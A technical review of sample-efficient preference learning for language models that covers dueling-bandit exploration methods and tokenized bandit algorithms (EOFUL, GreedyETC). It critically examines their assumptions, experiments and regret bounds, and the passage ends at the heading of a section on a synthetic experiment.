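People often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give each a score. In a dueling bandit, the algorithm shows two options in each round and observes only which one the user chose. With the Bradley-Terry model, these choices are enough to train a reward model from scratch, or to correct one that disagrees with the user.

The usual measure of regret for one round compares the best answer with the average of the two that the user saw:

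r*(best answer) − (r*(first answer) + r*(second answer))/2

A method can therefore lose reward even when one of its two answers is the best possible, because it includes the other partly to gather information. If the two answers are nearly identical, the user loses little by seeing both, but the choice between them gives the algorithm little information.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues tested ways of choosing the pair without changing the language model. For each prompt, the small model Gemini Nano generated 100 answers, and an exploration algorithm picked two of them to compare. The researchers used these comparisons to train a small network that computes a reward from Gemini Nano's internal representation of an answer. The system then answered new prompts by best-of-n with the learned reward.

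The most successful algorithm was double Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling keeps a range of reward functions that fit the data so far, picks one at random and chooses the answer with the highest reward under that function. Double Thompson sampling does this twice, so both answers in the pair have some chance of being the best. It reached high win rates with far fewer comparisons than showing two random answers. It also beat an algorithm that chose the pair with the most uncertain outcome. That approach can waste comparisons on answers that earlier feedback has shown to be poor.

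In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish between learning from live users and from paid annotators. With live users, the quality of every answer shown matters, so the method picks both answers by Thompson sampling. Annotators can safely see a bad answer, so the second answer can be the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. In their experiments, the rule for live users gave the best answers during learning, while the rule for annotators produced a better final model for the same number of comparisons.

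In a summarization task, Liu and colleagues' method, SEA, needed 2 to 5 times fewer comparisons than sampling pairs at random from the current model. SEA also updates the language model's weights, so it is not an inference-time method. To test how much these updates mattered, Liu and colleagues also ran a version with a frozen model, a learned reward and best-of-n selection, as Dwaracherla and colleagues had done. This version stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because comparisons can correct the reward but not the range of responses the frozen model generates.

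In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also update the language model. Starting from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, they used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate of ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Their method also updates both models continuously and changes the training rule to keep performance from collapsing, so better exploration doesn't account for all of this tenfold saving. They extrapolate that the saving would be thousandfold at one million comparisons.

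The main experiments in all three papers used a reward model in place of human judges. They show that the methods can recover an unknown reward efficiently, but human choices may be less consistent and may not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### Learning one user's preferences with a frozen model

In *T-POP*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim to learn an individual user's taste from a few dozen comparisons, because tens of thousands are far too many to ask of one person. Their method leaves the language model unchanged. It generates two answers to each query, the user picks one, and the system then retrains a small reward network on all the comparisons so far.

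T-POP builds two answers token by token, but it receives feedback only on the complete answers. For the first answer, it chooses each token by adding the language model's probability to a weighted reward estimate, much as ARGS does. For the second, it also adds a bonus for tokens that would take the answer in a direction where the reward network is uncertain. Once learning ends, it freezes the reward network and generates only the first kind of answer.

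GPT-4o played the user in the experiments, with instructions to prefer answers that were, for example, more concise or more uplifting. The most detailed results are for the concise preference with Llama-3.1-8B, with ARMO-RM scoring the answers:

| Method | Comparisons used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 0 | 0.39 |
| Stating the preference in the prompt | 0 | 0.44 |
| Linear Alignment | 0 | 0.53 |
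| AMULET | 0 | 0.67 |
| T-POP | 5 | 0.56 |
| T-POP | 10 | 0.63 |
| T-POP, after convergence | Up to 100 | 0.66 |

T-POP's scores rose steeply over the first 20 comparisons and peaked after 40 to 60. Linear Alignment and AMULET adjust the model's token probabilities without collecting comparisons. Across three language models, four preferences and four datasets, T-POP's average score was 14.7% higher than AMULET's, although the two were practically tied on Llama-3.1-8B. After 20 comparisons, T-POP scored 0.64 when it explored using its uncertainty bonus and 0.51 when the second answer was a random sample.

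Much of T-POP's improvement over an untrained reward network probably comes from something other than the user's choices, at least for the preference that Qu and colleagues tested with false feedback. They reversed some of the choices at random, and the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649 when they reversed 30%, which they interpret as robustness to noise. But with 50% reversed, the choices carry no information about the user's preference, and the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.451 for the untrained network. More than three-quarters of the improvement therefore remained. Even with 90% reversed, which should have trained the network to favor the opposite, the score was 0.493, still above the untrained network's.

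T-POP also takes a lot of computation. At each step, it considers the 40 most probable next tokens for each of its two unfinished answers and scores every candidate as a continuation of both. Producing two 128-token answers for one comparison can therefore require about 20,000 reward estimates. A query took 23 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for AMULET.

Qu and colleagues support T-POP with two regret bounds from earlier work, but neither directly covers it. The first, for dueling bandits with neural networks, grows in proportion to d√T, where d measures the complexity of the reward and T is the number of rounds. It assumes the algorithm can search all its options for the best one, but T-POP chooses one token at a time and may miss the best complete answer. The second, from Shin and colleagues, is for bandits whose choices are tokens and grows in proportion to L√T, where L is the maximum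 length. It requires a special assumption about how utility changes as texts get longer, and it applies to linear bandit algorithms, whereas T-POP's reward is a neural network.

Even if the second bound applied, it would be too weak to explain success after a few dozen comparisons. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is L√T, which is 1,280 for L = 128 and T = 100. If regret is at most 1 per round, the total over those 100 rounds cannot exceed 100. The bound becomes informative only after L² rounds, which here is more than 16,000 comparisons.

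## Token selection as a bandit problem: setting, impossibility results and assumptions

To support T-POP, Qu and colleagues cite the L√T bound from the tokenized bandit problem, in which an algorithm uses users' ratings of its finished answers to learn which tokens to choose. Shin and colleagues show that this is impossible in general, but prove that it is possible under certain assumptions about how a text's utility changes as the text grows. The value of their guarantees therefore depends on whether those assumptions are realistic.

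### Two versions of the problem

In each of T rounds, a user sends a query and the algorithm writes an answer of at most L tokens, one at a time, without being able to take any back. Once it picks the end token, the user reads the answer and the algorithm observes the answer's utility plus bounded random noise, with no feedback on individual tokens. Shin and colleagues measure cumulative regret against the best complete answer in each round.

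If every query had its own unrelated utility function, earlier ratings would be useless. The two versions of the problem avoid this in different ways.

In the tokenized linear bandit, queries can vary, but utility is a weighted sum of the d numbers in an embedding of the query and the text:

u(x, y) = θ₁e₁(x, y) + … + θ_d e_d(x, y)

The algorithm can compute the embedding of any text, finished or not, and has to learn only the weights θ. Suppose the embedding had two numbers, one for brevity and one for formality, and the user's weights were 0.8 and −0.2. An answer that scores 0.5 on both would have a utility of 0.3. Because the weights are the same in every round, a rating of one answer helps the algorithm estimate the utility of answers to other queries. Real embeddings are harder to interpret, and those in Shin and colleagues' experiments have 4,096 numbers.

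The linear version also covers a frozen language model that is only partly aligned with the user. Utility is then a mixture of a known function of the model's probability and an unknown linear function of the embedding. Appending the known function's value to the embedding makes this a linear bandit with d + 1 weights.

In the tokenized multi-armed bandit, the query is the same in every round and utility can be any function of the answer. Writing such a utility as a weighted sum generally requires a separate weight for every possible answer, so results for the linear version do not carry over.

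### Why learning fails without more structure

Shin and colleagues prove that in the linear version any algorithm can suffer regret of order

T × (1 − 1/2^(L−2))

The hard case has a vocabulary of two tokens. For each query, one randomly chosen answer of L tokens has a utility of 1, and the answer that differs from it only in the last token has a utility just below 1. Every other text, including unfinished ones, has a utility of 0. The algorithm therefore has no information about which token to choose until only the last one remains. With L = 30, its average reward is at most about four billionths per round, and it doesn't improve with experience because the answer with a utility of 1 is chosen anew for each query.

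The difficulty is finding the answer, not learning the weights. An algorithm that computed the embeddings of all 2³⁰ (about a billion) answers would find the good one at once, because only two of the embeddings are nonzero. The proof treats the algorithm as guessing, so the result applies to algorithms that cannot search exhaustively.

In the multi-armed version, each complete answer is an arm. The standard lower bound for K arms is of order √(KT), and Shin and colleagues obtain a worst-case regret of order

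min(√(V^L × T), T)

Their experiments allow 15 candidate tokens at each of 30 positions, which gives about 2 × 10³⁵ sequences. Counting only those that finish with the end token still leaves about 2 × 10³³. The square root stays above T until the number of rounds exceeds the number of sequences, so for any realistic T the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

Having only one rating per answer can itself make learning harder. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a two-step problem whose rewards depend on d parameters. The number of rounds the learner needs grows like d² if it sees a reward after each step, but exponentially in d if it sees only the total at the end.

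They also show that learning is feasible if coverability is low. Coverability measures how widely the candidate policies spread over possible situations. If each candidate policy gives one fixed answer to a query, coverability is the number of different answers the candidates give, which can be as high as V^L. Assuming low coverability therefore requires prior knowledge that rules out most answers.

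### The link to bandit tree search

Writing an answer token by token is like descending a tree whose branches are tokens and whose leaves are complete answers. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) studied the search for the best leaf in binary trees of depth D, where each leaf has a noisy payoff between 0 and 1. Shin and colleagues prove that the yes-or-no versions of this search problem and token selection, which ask whether any leaf or answer is worth at least a given amount, can be converted into each other.

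UCT, a well-known tree search algorithm, applies an upper confidence bound like UCB1's at every branching point. Coquelin and Munos show that it can be extremely slow. In their example, leaving the best path at the first step gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, leaving at the second gives (D − 2)/D, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Staying on the path to the end gives 1. The early exits have such high rewards that UCT rarely explores further. Even a variant with more exploration would need at least 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ rounds to find the best leaf of a tree of depth 20, and the lower bound for ordinary UCT is even larger.

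Treating every leaf as a separate arm is safer, but the regret bound then grows with the number of leaves, 2^D. Coquelin and Munos therefore make a smoothness assumption that below any branching point at depth d, every leaf's value is within δ_d of the best leaf's value there. A few visits to a branch are then enough to put an upper bound on the value of its leaves. If δ_d shrinks exponentially with depth, then for a given number of near-optimal leaves, the regret bound for their algorithm, BAST, depends on depth only through a logarithm of the tree's size. In simulations on trees up to 20 levels deep, BAST had lower regret than the version with one arm per leaf.

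Shin and colleagues consider smoothness a strong assumption because it directly limits how much payoffs can differ within a branch. Their assumption instead compares two branches at the same depth.

### The three assumptions

The monotonicity assumption applies only after the end token. Adding more end tokens leaves the utility unchanged, and adding ordinary text can only lower it. The assumption is harmless, and it means that short answers can be padded in the proofs to give all answers the same length.

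The small single-level deviation assumption compares the best answer with any other answer, both cut just after the first token on which they differ. It requires the utilities of the two fragments to differ by at most ε, where ε is of order 1/√T and T is the number of rounds. Without this limit, a fixed loss at the first differing token could recur in every round, and regret would grow in proportion to T. But the assumption becomes stricter as T grows, even though users' tastes do not depend on T. If the constant is 1, ε is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds and 0.001 for a million.

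The third assumption is diminishing distance with more commons (DDMC). For any two texts y and z of equal length and any token τ, it requires

|u(x, yτ) − u(x, zτ)| ≤ |u(x, y) − u(x, z)|

In other words, adding the same token to both texts never widens the gap in their utility. The multi-armed version uses a variant in which every text in the formula is followed by an end token, so each is an answer a user could rate.

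DDMC is a strong condition because if two openings of equal length have the same utility, adding the same continuation to both must leave their utilities equal. The utility of an unfinished text must therefore reflect everything about it that will affect utility later.

Shin and colleagues call DDMC a complement to submodularity, a standard assumption of diminishing returns. Under submodularity and a form of monotonicity, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible utility. They argue that greedy choice comes much closer to the best possible utility under DDMC.

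### How greedy choice becomes nearly optimal

Greedy choice here means picking, at each position, the token that gives the text so far the highest utility. With 15 candidates and 30 positions, this takes at most 450 evaluations. A three-token answer to a question about a cold shows how the argument works. Suppose that the best answer is "Rest well tonight", but that "Sleep" has a slightly higher utility than "Rest" as a first token:

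| Tokens | Best answer | An answer that starts with "Sleep" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rest: 0.30 | Sleep: 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Rest well: 0.45 | Sleep well: at least 0.44 | At most 0.01 |
| 3 | Rest well tonight: 0.80 | Sleep well tonight: at least 0.79 | At most 0.01 |

Small deviation limits the gap after the first token, and DDMC keeps it from widening when both texts continue with "well" and "tonight". For the second and third tokens, the greedy algorithm can choose these or any better ones it finds. Shin and colleagues conclude that greedy choice loses at most ε in total.

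That conclusion does not quite follow, because DDMC limits the size of the gap but not its direction. Suppose that "Sleep in" has a utility of 0.47. The greedy algorithm picks it, which puts it 0.02 ahead of "Rest well". DDMC allows that lead to become a deficit of 0.02 at the next token, so that "Sleep in tonight" is worth 0.78 and no other ending is better. These numbers satisfy both assumptions at ε = 0.01, yet the greedy algorithm loses 2ε. In general, the assumptions guarantee only that it loses at most (L − 1)ε.

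The same assumptions imply that any answer no longer than the best one is nearly as good, losing at most Lε. Changing one token of the best answer causes a loss that small deviation limits to ε just after the change, and DDMC prevents that loss from growing as the remaining tokens follow. Each further change adds at most another ε.

If ε is of order 1/√T, then even an algorithm that picks tokens at random has total regret of at most order L√T over T rounds, provided that its answers are no longer than the best ones. This is no worse than the bound Shin and colleagues prove for their learning algorithm in the linear version. Taken literally, the assumptions therefore rule out bad answers as well as making good ones easy to find.

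Under small deviation alone, the difference in utility could still become large later in the answer, which is why Shin and colleagues say that small deviation is not very restrictive. DDMC prevents this growth. A narrower reading would apply small deviation only to tokens that a sensible algorithm might choose, such as the language model's most probable ones. The argument above would then cover all answers made from those tokens.

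### Looking several tokens ahead

Shin and colleagues also propose a weaker assumption, k-DDMC, which requires only that adding the same block of k tokens to two equally long texts does not widen the gap between them. The gap may widen within the block as long as it is no wider at the end than at the start. Under this assumption, the algorithm compares every possible block of k tokens and appends the best one. Shin and colleagues outline how their proofs would extend to this case but leave the details to the reader.

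Lookahead needs many more evaluations as k grows. With 15 candidate tokens and k = 3, each step compares 3,375 blocks, so a 30-token answer takes 33,750 evaluations, compared with 450 at k = 1. For the same answer, k = 30 amounts to an exhaustive search over the candidate tokens.

A longer block helps when the tokens that determine an answer's meaning are close together. An algorithm that has written "The drug is" and looks two tokens ahead can compare "not safe" with "now safe" before choosing either. But if a block ends just after "not" or "now", the next block can still permanently separate the two texts in meaning, and k-DDMC fails as well.

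### Where the assumptions fail

An answer about a dangerous drug might open with "The drug is now" or "The drug is not". Neither opening is of much use to the reader yet, so they might both have a utility of 0.1. Adding "safe" turns the first into a dangerous falsehood worth 0 and the second into a correct warning worth 0.9. The gap in utility rises from 0 to 0.9, which violates DDMC.

No choice of values for the unfinished texts can satisfy both DDMC and small deviation in this example, because together they imply that changing one token of the best answer lowers its value by at most ε. If an unfinished text has the value of the answer it is likely to become, "The drug is not" is worth about 0.9 and "The drug is now" about 0. Adding "safe" then doesn't widen the gap, as DDMC requires, but the first departure from the best answer lowers the value by about 0.9, which violates small deviation.

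Yes-or-no questions violate the small deviation assumption. If the right answer to "Can I take these two medicines together?" is "No", a first token of "Yes" may lose nearly all the utility, while the assumption allows a loss of about 0.01 over 10,000 rounds.

Shin and colleagues defend the small-deviation assumption by arguing that one token makes almost no difference to a long text, and that texts of only a few tokens cannot yet differ much in utility. They add that choosing only among the model's most probable tokens leaves only reasonable candidates. This restriction can remove nonsense, but "Yes" and "No" are both likely to be among the most probable first tokens of an answer to a yes-or-no question.

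They defend DDMC by arguing that the more text two answers share at the end, the more similar the user's experience of them should be. Their plain-language summary puts this as "similar tokens lead to similar outcomes". This is plausible for two answers that give the same advice after different friendly openings, but much less so for a proof or a program, where an early mistake can make everything after it worthless.

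### Testing DDMC on real text

Shin and colleagues tested DDMC on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from models, and on the HH-RLHF conversations. They joined each query to its answers, cut pairs of texts to equal lengths and grouped the pairs by how many tokens the two texts shared at the end. They embedded each text by averaging the last-layer vectors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct over all the text's tokens. For each pair, they measured the ordinary distance between the two embeddings and the difference in a linear utility that weights every coordinate equally.

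On average, the gap shrank as the number of shared tokens rose, more sharply on HH-RLHF. It also tended to shrink on two other datasets and with other distance measures. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they verified DDMC only on average, while their theorem needs it to hold for every pair. If nine gaps shrink from 0.10 to 0.05 and the tenth grows from 0.10 to 0.40, the average still falls, from 0.10 to 0.085.

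The groups also contain different pairs of texts. Two answers with a long ending in common may be more alike in other ways, so a smaller gap does not show that the shared tokens reduced it. A direct test would measure the gap for the same pair before and after adding a shared token.

Averaging over tokens also tends to shrink the gap, whatever the texts mean. Appending a token with the same vector to two m-token texts multiplies the difference between their averages by m/(m + 1), which is a 20% reduction for four-token texts. The calculation is not exact for Llama, because its vector for a token depends on the text before it, but this effect could explain some of the measured decline.

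The most important limitation is that the test measured embeddings, not how users rate the texts. Texts with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", and argues that similarity between embeddings mainly reflects topic and misses negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ by only two words. Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

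These examples come from other embedding models, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) finds that further training can make embeddings much more sensitive to negation. But an embedding that is insensitive to negation would also limit which users the linear version can represent. Shin and colleagues assume that the weights θ and the embeddings both have length at most 1. Two embeddings of length 1 with a similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, so their utilities can differ by at most 0.2. If a text and its negation were that similar, no weights could represent a user who rates the text 0.9 and its negation 0. The embedding might still satisfy DDMC, but only because it leaves out a difference that matters to the user.

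### What the theorem explains about greedy decoding

Shin and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why greedy decoding works so well. To apply the theorem, they define utility as the text's probability under the model. But these probabilities do not always satisfy DDMC. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4 as the first token. After A, the most probable next token has probability 0.3, while after B, a token C has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding returns a text with probability 0.18, although BC has probability 0.36. If C has probability 0.1 after A, adding C to both openings widens the gap between their probabilities from 0.20 to 0.30, which violates DDMC.

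Even when greedy decoding finds the most probable text, that text may not be the most useful. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls maximising probability the wrong objective because it is optimal only if every text except one exact target is equally worthless.

The evidence on greedy decoding has also become more mixed. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that greedy decoding did better than sampling on most of the tasks they tested, and Shin and colleagues cite this as the pattern to be explained. But Song and colleagues also found that small models using best-of-n could match or surpass much larger ones such as GPT-4-Turbo.

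On some reasoning models, greedy decoding does much worse than sampling. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reaches 61.7% accuracy with greedy decoding and 73.3% with sampling, because greedy decoding easily gets stuck in a loop or hits the length limit. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) finds differences of 12 to 18 percentage points for a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, but at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math. However, in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), a greedy method for a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model beat three sampling methods by 0.6 to 0.7 points on questions about charts.

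Shin and colleagues concede that sampling can be better for open-ended creative writing, and conjecture that the best decoding method depends on the task. In their experiment, a greedy algorithm that knew the true utility function did not always find the best answer. In one of the last rounds, its answer had a utility of 22.87, compared with 28.34 for their learning algorithm's answer.

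## Two token-level bandit algorithms and their regret bounds

Shin and colleagues propose one learning algorithm for each version of the tokenized bandit. EOFUL is for the linear version, in which queries vary, and GreedyETC is for the multi-armed version, in which every round has the same query. Both build an answer greedily, one token at a time, which is nearly optimal under DDMC and small single-level deviation. EOFUL estimates the utility of an unfinished answer from ratings of finished answers, whereas GreedyETC sends the unfinished answer to users and averages their ratings.

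### EOFUL: optimism at every token

EOFUL keeps a confidence region, the set of weight vectors θ that are still plausible given the ratings so far. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, built this kind of region for ordinary linear bandits, where an algorithm picks a whole option at once. EOFUL uses it for each token:

1. A user sends a query, and the answer starts out empty.
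2. For every candidate token, the algorithm computes the embedding of the query and the answer so far with that token added.
3. It gives each candidate the highest utility that any weight vector in the region would assign to it, and appends the candidate with the highest value.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it picks the end token or reaches the length limit.
5. The user reads the answer, and the algorithm observes one rating.
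6. It re-estimates the weights and updates the region.

The estimate comes from ridge regression, which fits the ratings while penalizing large weights. Let e be the embedding of a rated answer, written as a column of d numbers. The algorithm keeps a d × d matrix Σ, which starts as the identity matrix times a constant λ and grows by e eᵀ after each rating. The estimate θ̂ is Σ⁻¹ times the sum of all past embeddings, each multiplied by its rating. The region contains every θ for which

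(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ β

and the highest utility it allows for a text with embedding e is

θ̂ᵀe + √β × √(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e)

This has the same form as UCB1, an estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is large when few rated answers had embeddings pointing in a similar direction. EOFUL's name refers to "excessive optimism" because the algorithm is optimistic about the weights and also assumes that a promising opening will lead to a good answer.

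### One round by hand

Suppose the embedding has two numbers, brevity and formality, and the user's true weights are 0.8 and −0.2. The only tokens are "Yes", "Indeed" and the end token. Three earlier answers all had the embedding (1, 0) and received ratings of 0.8. With λ = 1, Σ then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the estimated weights are 0.6 and 0. Set √β = 0.5. The candidates for the first position are:

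| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated utility | Bonus | Optimistic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Indeed | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| End token | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EOFUL picks "Indeed", although "Yes" has the higher estimate, because no earlier answer was formal and the user might like formality. For the second position, suppose "Indeed yes" has the embedding (0.4, 0.7) and "Indeed indeed" has (0.2, 0.6). Their optimistic utilities are 0.60 and 0.42. Ending the answer after "Indeed" keeps its value at 0.72, which is higher than both, so the algorithm stops.

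The user's true utility for "Indeed" is only 0.24. If the rating equals this, ridge regression changes the estimated weights to 0.596 and −0.028. With the same radius, the optimistic utilities become 0.67 for "Yes" and 0.60 for "Indeed", so EOFUL would start with "Yes" if the query were repeated. One low rating is enough to correct the choice here because there are only two weights to learn.

Real embeddings make this much harder. Shin and colleagues set β to

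σ² × (2 + 4d log(1 + tL/d) + 8 log(4/δ))

where σ is the largest possible noise in a rating, t is the round and δ is the allowed probability that the region ever excludes the true weights. With σ = 0.1, d = 4,096, L = 30 and δ = 0.0001, √β is about 27 after 10,000 rounds, while the theory limits utilities to at most 1. For an embedding of length 1, the bonus falls below 1 only after about 700 rated answers whose embeddings point in exactly the same direction. With this β, EOFUL would spend a very long time exploring.

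Each round also requires up to V × L embeddings, and the matrix Σ has about 17 million entries when d = 4,096. To save computation, Shin and colleagues suggest a variant from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues that updates the estimate only occasionally.

### EOFUL's regret bound

Shin and colleagues state that EOFUL's cumulative regret is at most of order

c × L × √(d × T × log T)

where d is the number of weights and c is a constant from an extra assumption. EOFUL needs the assumption because it sees ratings only of finished answers but uses the estimated weights to compare unfinished ones. Suppose that finished answers had nonzero numbers only in the second half of the embedding, and unfinished answers only in the first half. No rating would then reveal anything about the weights that decide which token to pick.

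To exclude such cases, the assumption requires every prefix's embedding to be at most c times as large as the finished answer's, where the size of an embedding e is √(eᵀΣe). Shin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for an assistant whose user keeps asking about similar things, but concede that the condition depends on Σ, and therefore on which answers the algorithm has chosen. The regret still grows more slowly than T if c grows more slowly than √T.

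The proof uses a different measure of size, √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e), which is the uncertainty term in the bonus. A small c under the stated definition does not guarantee a small c in the proof. For example, suppose Σ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, a finished answer has the embedding (0.7, 0.1), and one of its prefixes has the embedding (0.1, 0.7). The prefix is only 0.17 times as large as the answer by the stated measure, but its uncertainty is 5.7 times as large.

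### How the proof follows the best answer

The proof pads the best answer and EOFUL's answer with end tokens until they are equally long, then compares them one token at a time. The level-k regret is

u(first k tokens of the best answer) − u(first k tokens of EOFUL's answer)

Suppose that the best answer starts with "Rest well" and EOFUL has written "Sleep in". To bound the level-2 regret, the proof imagines that EOFUL had followed its own first token with the best answer's second token, which gives "Sleep well". It then gets from "Rest well" to "Sleep in" in three steps:

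1. "Rest well" and "Sleep well" end in the same token, so by DDMC their gap is no larger than the gap between "Rest" and "Sleep", which is the size of the level-1 regret.
2. EOFUL considered "well" after "Sleep" and chose "in", so "Sleep in" has at least as high an optimistic utility as "Sleep well". If the true weights are in the confidence region, that is at least the true utility of "Sleep well".
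3. The optimistic utility of "Sleep in" exceeds its true utility by some estimation error.

The level-2 regret is therefore at most the size of the level-1 regret plus one estimation error. Repeating the argument for every later token shows that the regret of the whole answer is at most the loss at the first token where the two answers differ, plus L estimation errors. Small deviation limits that loss to order 1/√T.

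Each error is at most 2√β times the uncertainty about that prefix, which is at most c times the uncertainty about the finished answer. This gives the factor c × L. The rest is the standard linear bandit analysis. Every rating reduces the uncertainty in the direction of the rated answer, so the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, add up to at most about 2d log(1 + T/d) over T rounds. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the uncertainties is then at most of order √(d × T × log T).

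That sum still has to be multiplied by √β, and here the published proof makes a mistake. Its last line treats β as a constant, although the formula for β contains the term 4d log(1 + tL/d). Including it gives a weaker bound:

c × L × d × √T × log T

In ordinary linear bandits, regret can grow as √d when the algorithm chooses among K options in each round. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves an upper bound of order √(Td), with an extra factor of about (log K)^(3/2), and a lower bound of order √(Td). If every possible answer is an option, log K is proportional to L, but the algorithm would have to compare up to V^L answers in every round. EOFUL avoids that search, but its proof does not establish the √d rate.

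The corrected regret bound still grows more slowly than T, but it takes much longer to become informative. With L = 30, d = 4,097, c = 1.25 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the printed bound falls below the trivial limit of 1 per round only after about 106 million rounds, and the corrected bound only after about 22 trillion.

The proof also has the same gap as the argument for greedy choice, since DDMC allows a lead over the best answer to become an equally large deficit. The proof avoids this case by assuming that no level's regret is negative. The L√T rate still holds without that assumption, because under the other assumptions even random token choices have regret that grows no faster than L√T, provided that the answers are no longer than the best ones. The bound is therefore little evidence that EOFUL learns anything useful.

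### GreedyETC: testing one position at a time

GreedyETC handles the case where every round has the same query and utility has no known form, so there are no shared weights to estimate. It applies explore-then-commit at each position. For each possible token, it adds the token to the current prefix, closes the answer with an end token and shows it to N users. It then keeps the token with the highest average rating and moves on to the next position. When it chooses the end token or reaches the length limit, it shows the resulting answer to everyone in the remaining rounds.

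Suppose the tokens are "Rest", "now" and the end token, L = 3 and N = 100. For the first position, 100 users rate "Rest", another 100 rate "Now", and 100 more rate an empty answer. If the averages are 0.60, 0.20 and 0, the algorithm keeps "Rest". It then tests "Rest now", "Rest rest" and "Rest" alone, which average 0.70, 0.30 and 0.60, and keeps "Rest now". Only the end token still fits, so the algorithm commits to that answer after 600 rounds.

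GreedyETC needs neither an embedding nor the constant c, because people rate the fragments directly. But hundreds of users receive answers that stop after a word or two, and with a realistic length limit, most test answers would be incomplete.

Shin and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

V × L × T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3)

Testing V tokens at each of L positions takes V × L × N rounds, each with a regret of at most 1. With high probability, an average of N ratings is within √(2 log T / N) of the true utility, so picking the best average costs at most twice that margin. DDMC carries the loss forward as it does for EOFUL, with the same gap in the argument, and the final answer is worse than the best one by at most about 2L√(2 log T / N). The total regret is therefore at most about

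V × L × N + 2 × L × T × √(2 log T / N)

The theorem follows from setting N = T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3). A smaller N, about (T√(2 log T)/V)^(2/3), balances the two terms better and reduces the factor V in the bound to V^(1/3).

The abstract gives a different bound, L√(T^(2/3)) up to logarithms, which equals L × T^(1/3). The abstract of the version that Shin and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has the same expression. The theorem, its proof and the paper's introduction all give T^(2/3), which is 10,000 at a million rounds, while T^(1/3) is 100. The abstract's rate is impossible because, when only two one-token answers are worth considering, the problem is an ordinary two-armed bandit, whose worst-case regret is at least of order √T. The hard cases have arms that differ by about 1/√T, which the small-deviation assumption permits.

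Even with the correct bound, the algorithm needs a great many rounds. With 15 candidate tokens, L = 30 and T = 10,000, the recommended N is about 970. Testing the first position would take about 14,600 rounds, so the algorithm would run out of rounds before choosing any token. Exploring all 30 positions fits within T only when T reaches about two billion.

### Why the bound has no V^L factor

For GreedyETC to choose well, all the averages it compares must be accurate at once. By a union bound, the chance that any of them is badly wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, each at most 2/T⁴. Summing over all possible answers, of which there are up to V^L, would put a factor of V^L in the regret bound. With V = 15 tokens, L = 30 positions and T = 10,000 rounds, the sum would be far above 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

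GreedyETC never tests most of those answers. Once it has chosen its first token, errors in rating answers that start differently no longer matter. The proof therefore adds up the chances of error only along the path the algorithm follows, with V averages at each of L positions. In the example, that is 450 averages, and the chance that any of them is badly wrong is below one in a trillion. The path depends on earlier ratings, but each position uses fresh ones, so the algorithm's earlier choices do not bias the new averages.

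The imagined extension is the algorithm's own prefix plus one token from the best answer, so it is always one of the V answers the algorithm tests at that position.

### Reducing alignment to the linear version

EOFUL can also start from what a frozen model already does well. Shin and colleagues suppose that a user's utility is

u(x, y) = γ × v(π_ref(y | x)) + (1 − γ) × θᵀe(x, y)

Here v is a known increasing function such as the logarithm, γ is an unknown weight between 0 and 1, and θ represents the preferences that the model fails to capture. Appending v(π_ref(y | x)) to the embedding makes the first d weights (1 − γ)θ and the last weight γ, so EOFUL can learn both θ and γ from the same ratings.

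The regret bound carries over only if the combined utility satisfies DDMC, which it may not, even if both parts do. Suppose two texts of equal length differ by +0.3 in the first part and by −0.3 in the second. At γ = 0.5 the differences cancel. If adding the same token to both texts leaves the first difference unchanged and reduces the second to zero, both parts satisfy DDMC, but the combined gap grows from 0 to 0.15.

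The utility includes the model's probability, but no KL term keeps the policy close to π_ref. The KL divergence of a policy π from π_ref equals minus the average of log π_ref(y) over the policy's answers, minus the entropy of π. The usual KL penalty therefore favours answers that are probable under π_ref and also rewards the policy for spreading its choices over many answers. When v is the logarithm, the utility above has only the first effect, so its optimum is to return the single best answer every time.

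If that answer has 30 tokens, each with probability 0.5, the KL divergence is 20.8, whereas for best-of-128 it is at most 3.86. Restricting the choice to the model's most probable tokens is only a loose safeguard, because the fifteenth most probable token may still be very unlikely. Shin and colleagues say it is unclear how to express a KL penalty in bandit terms and leave the question for future work.

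### The synthetic experiment

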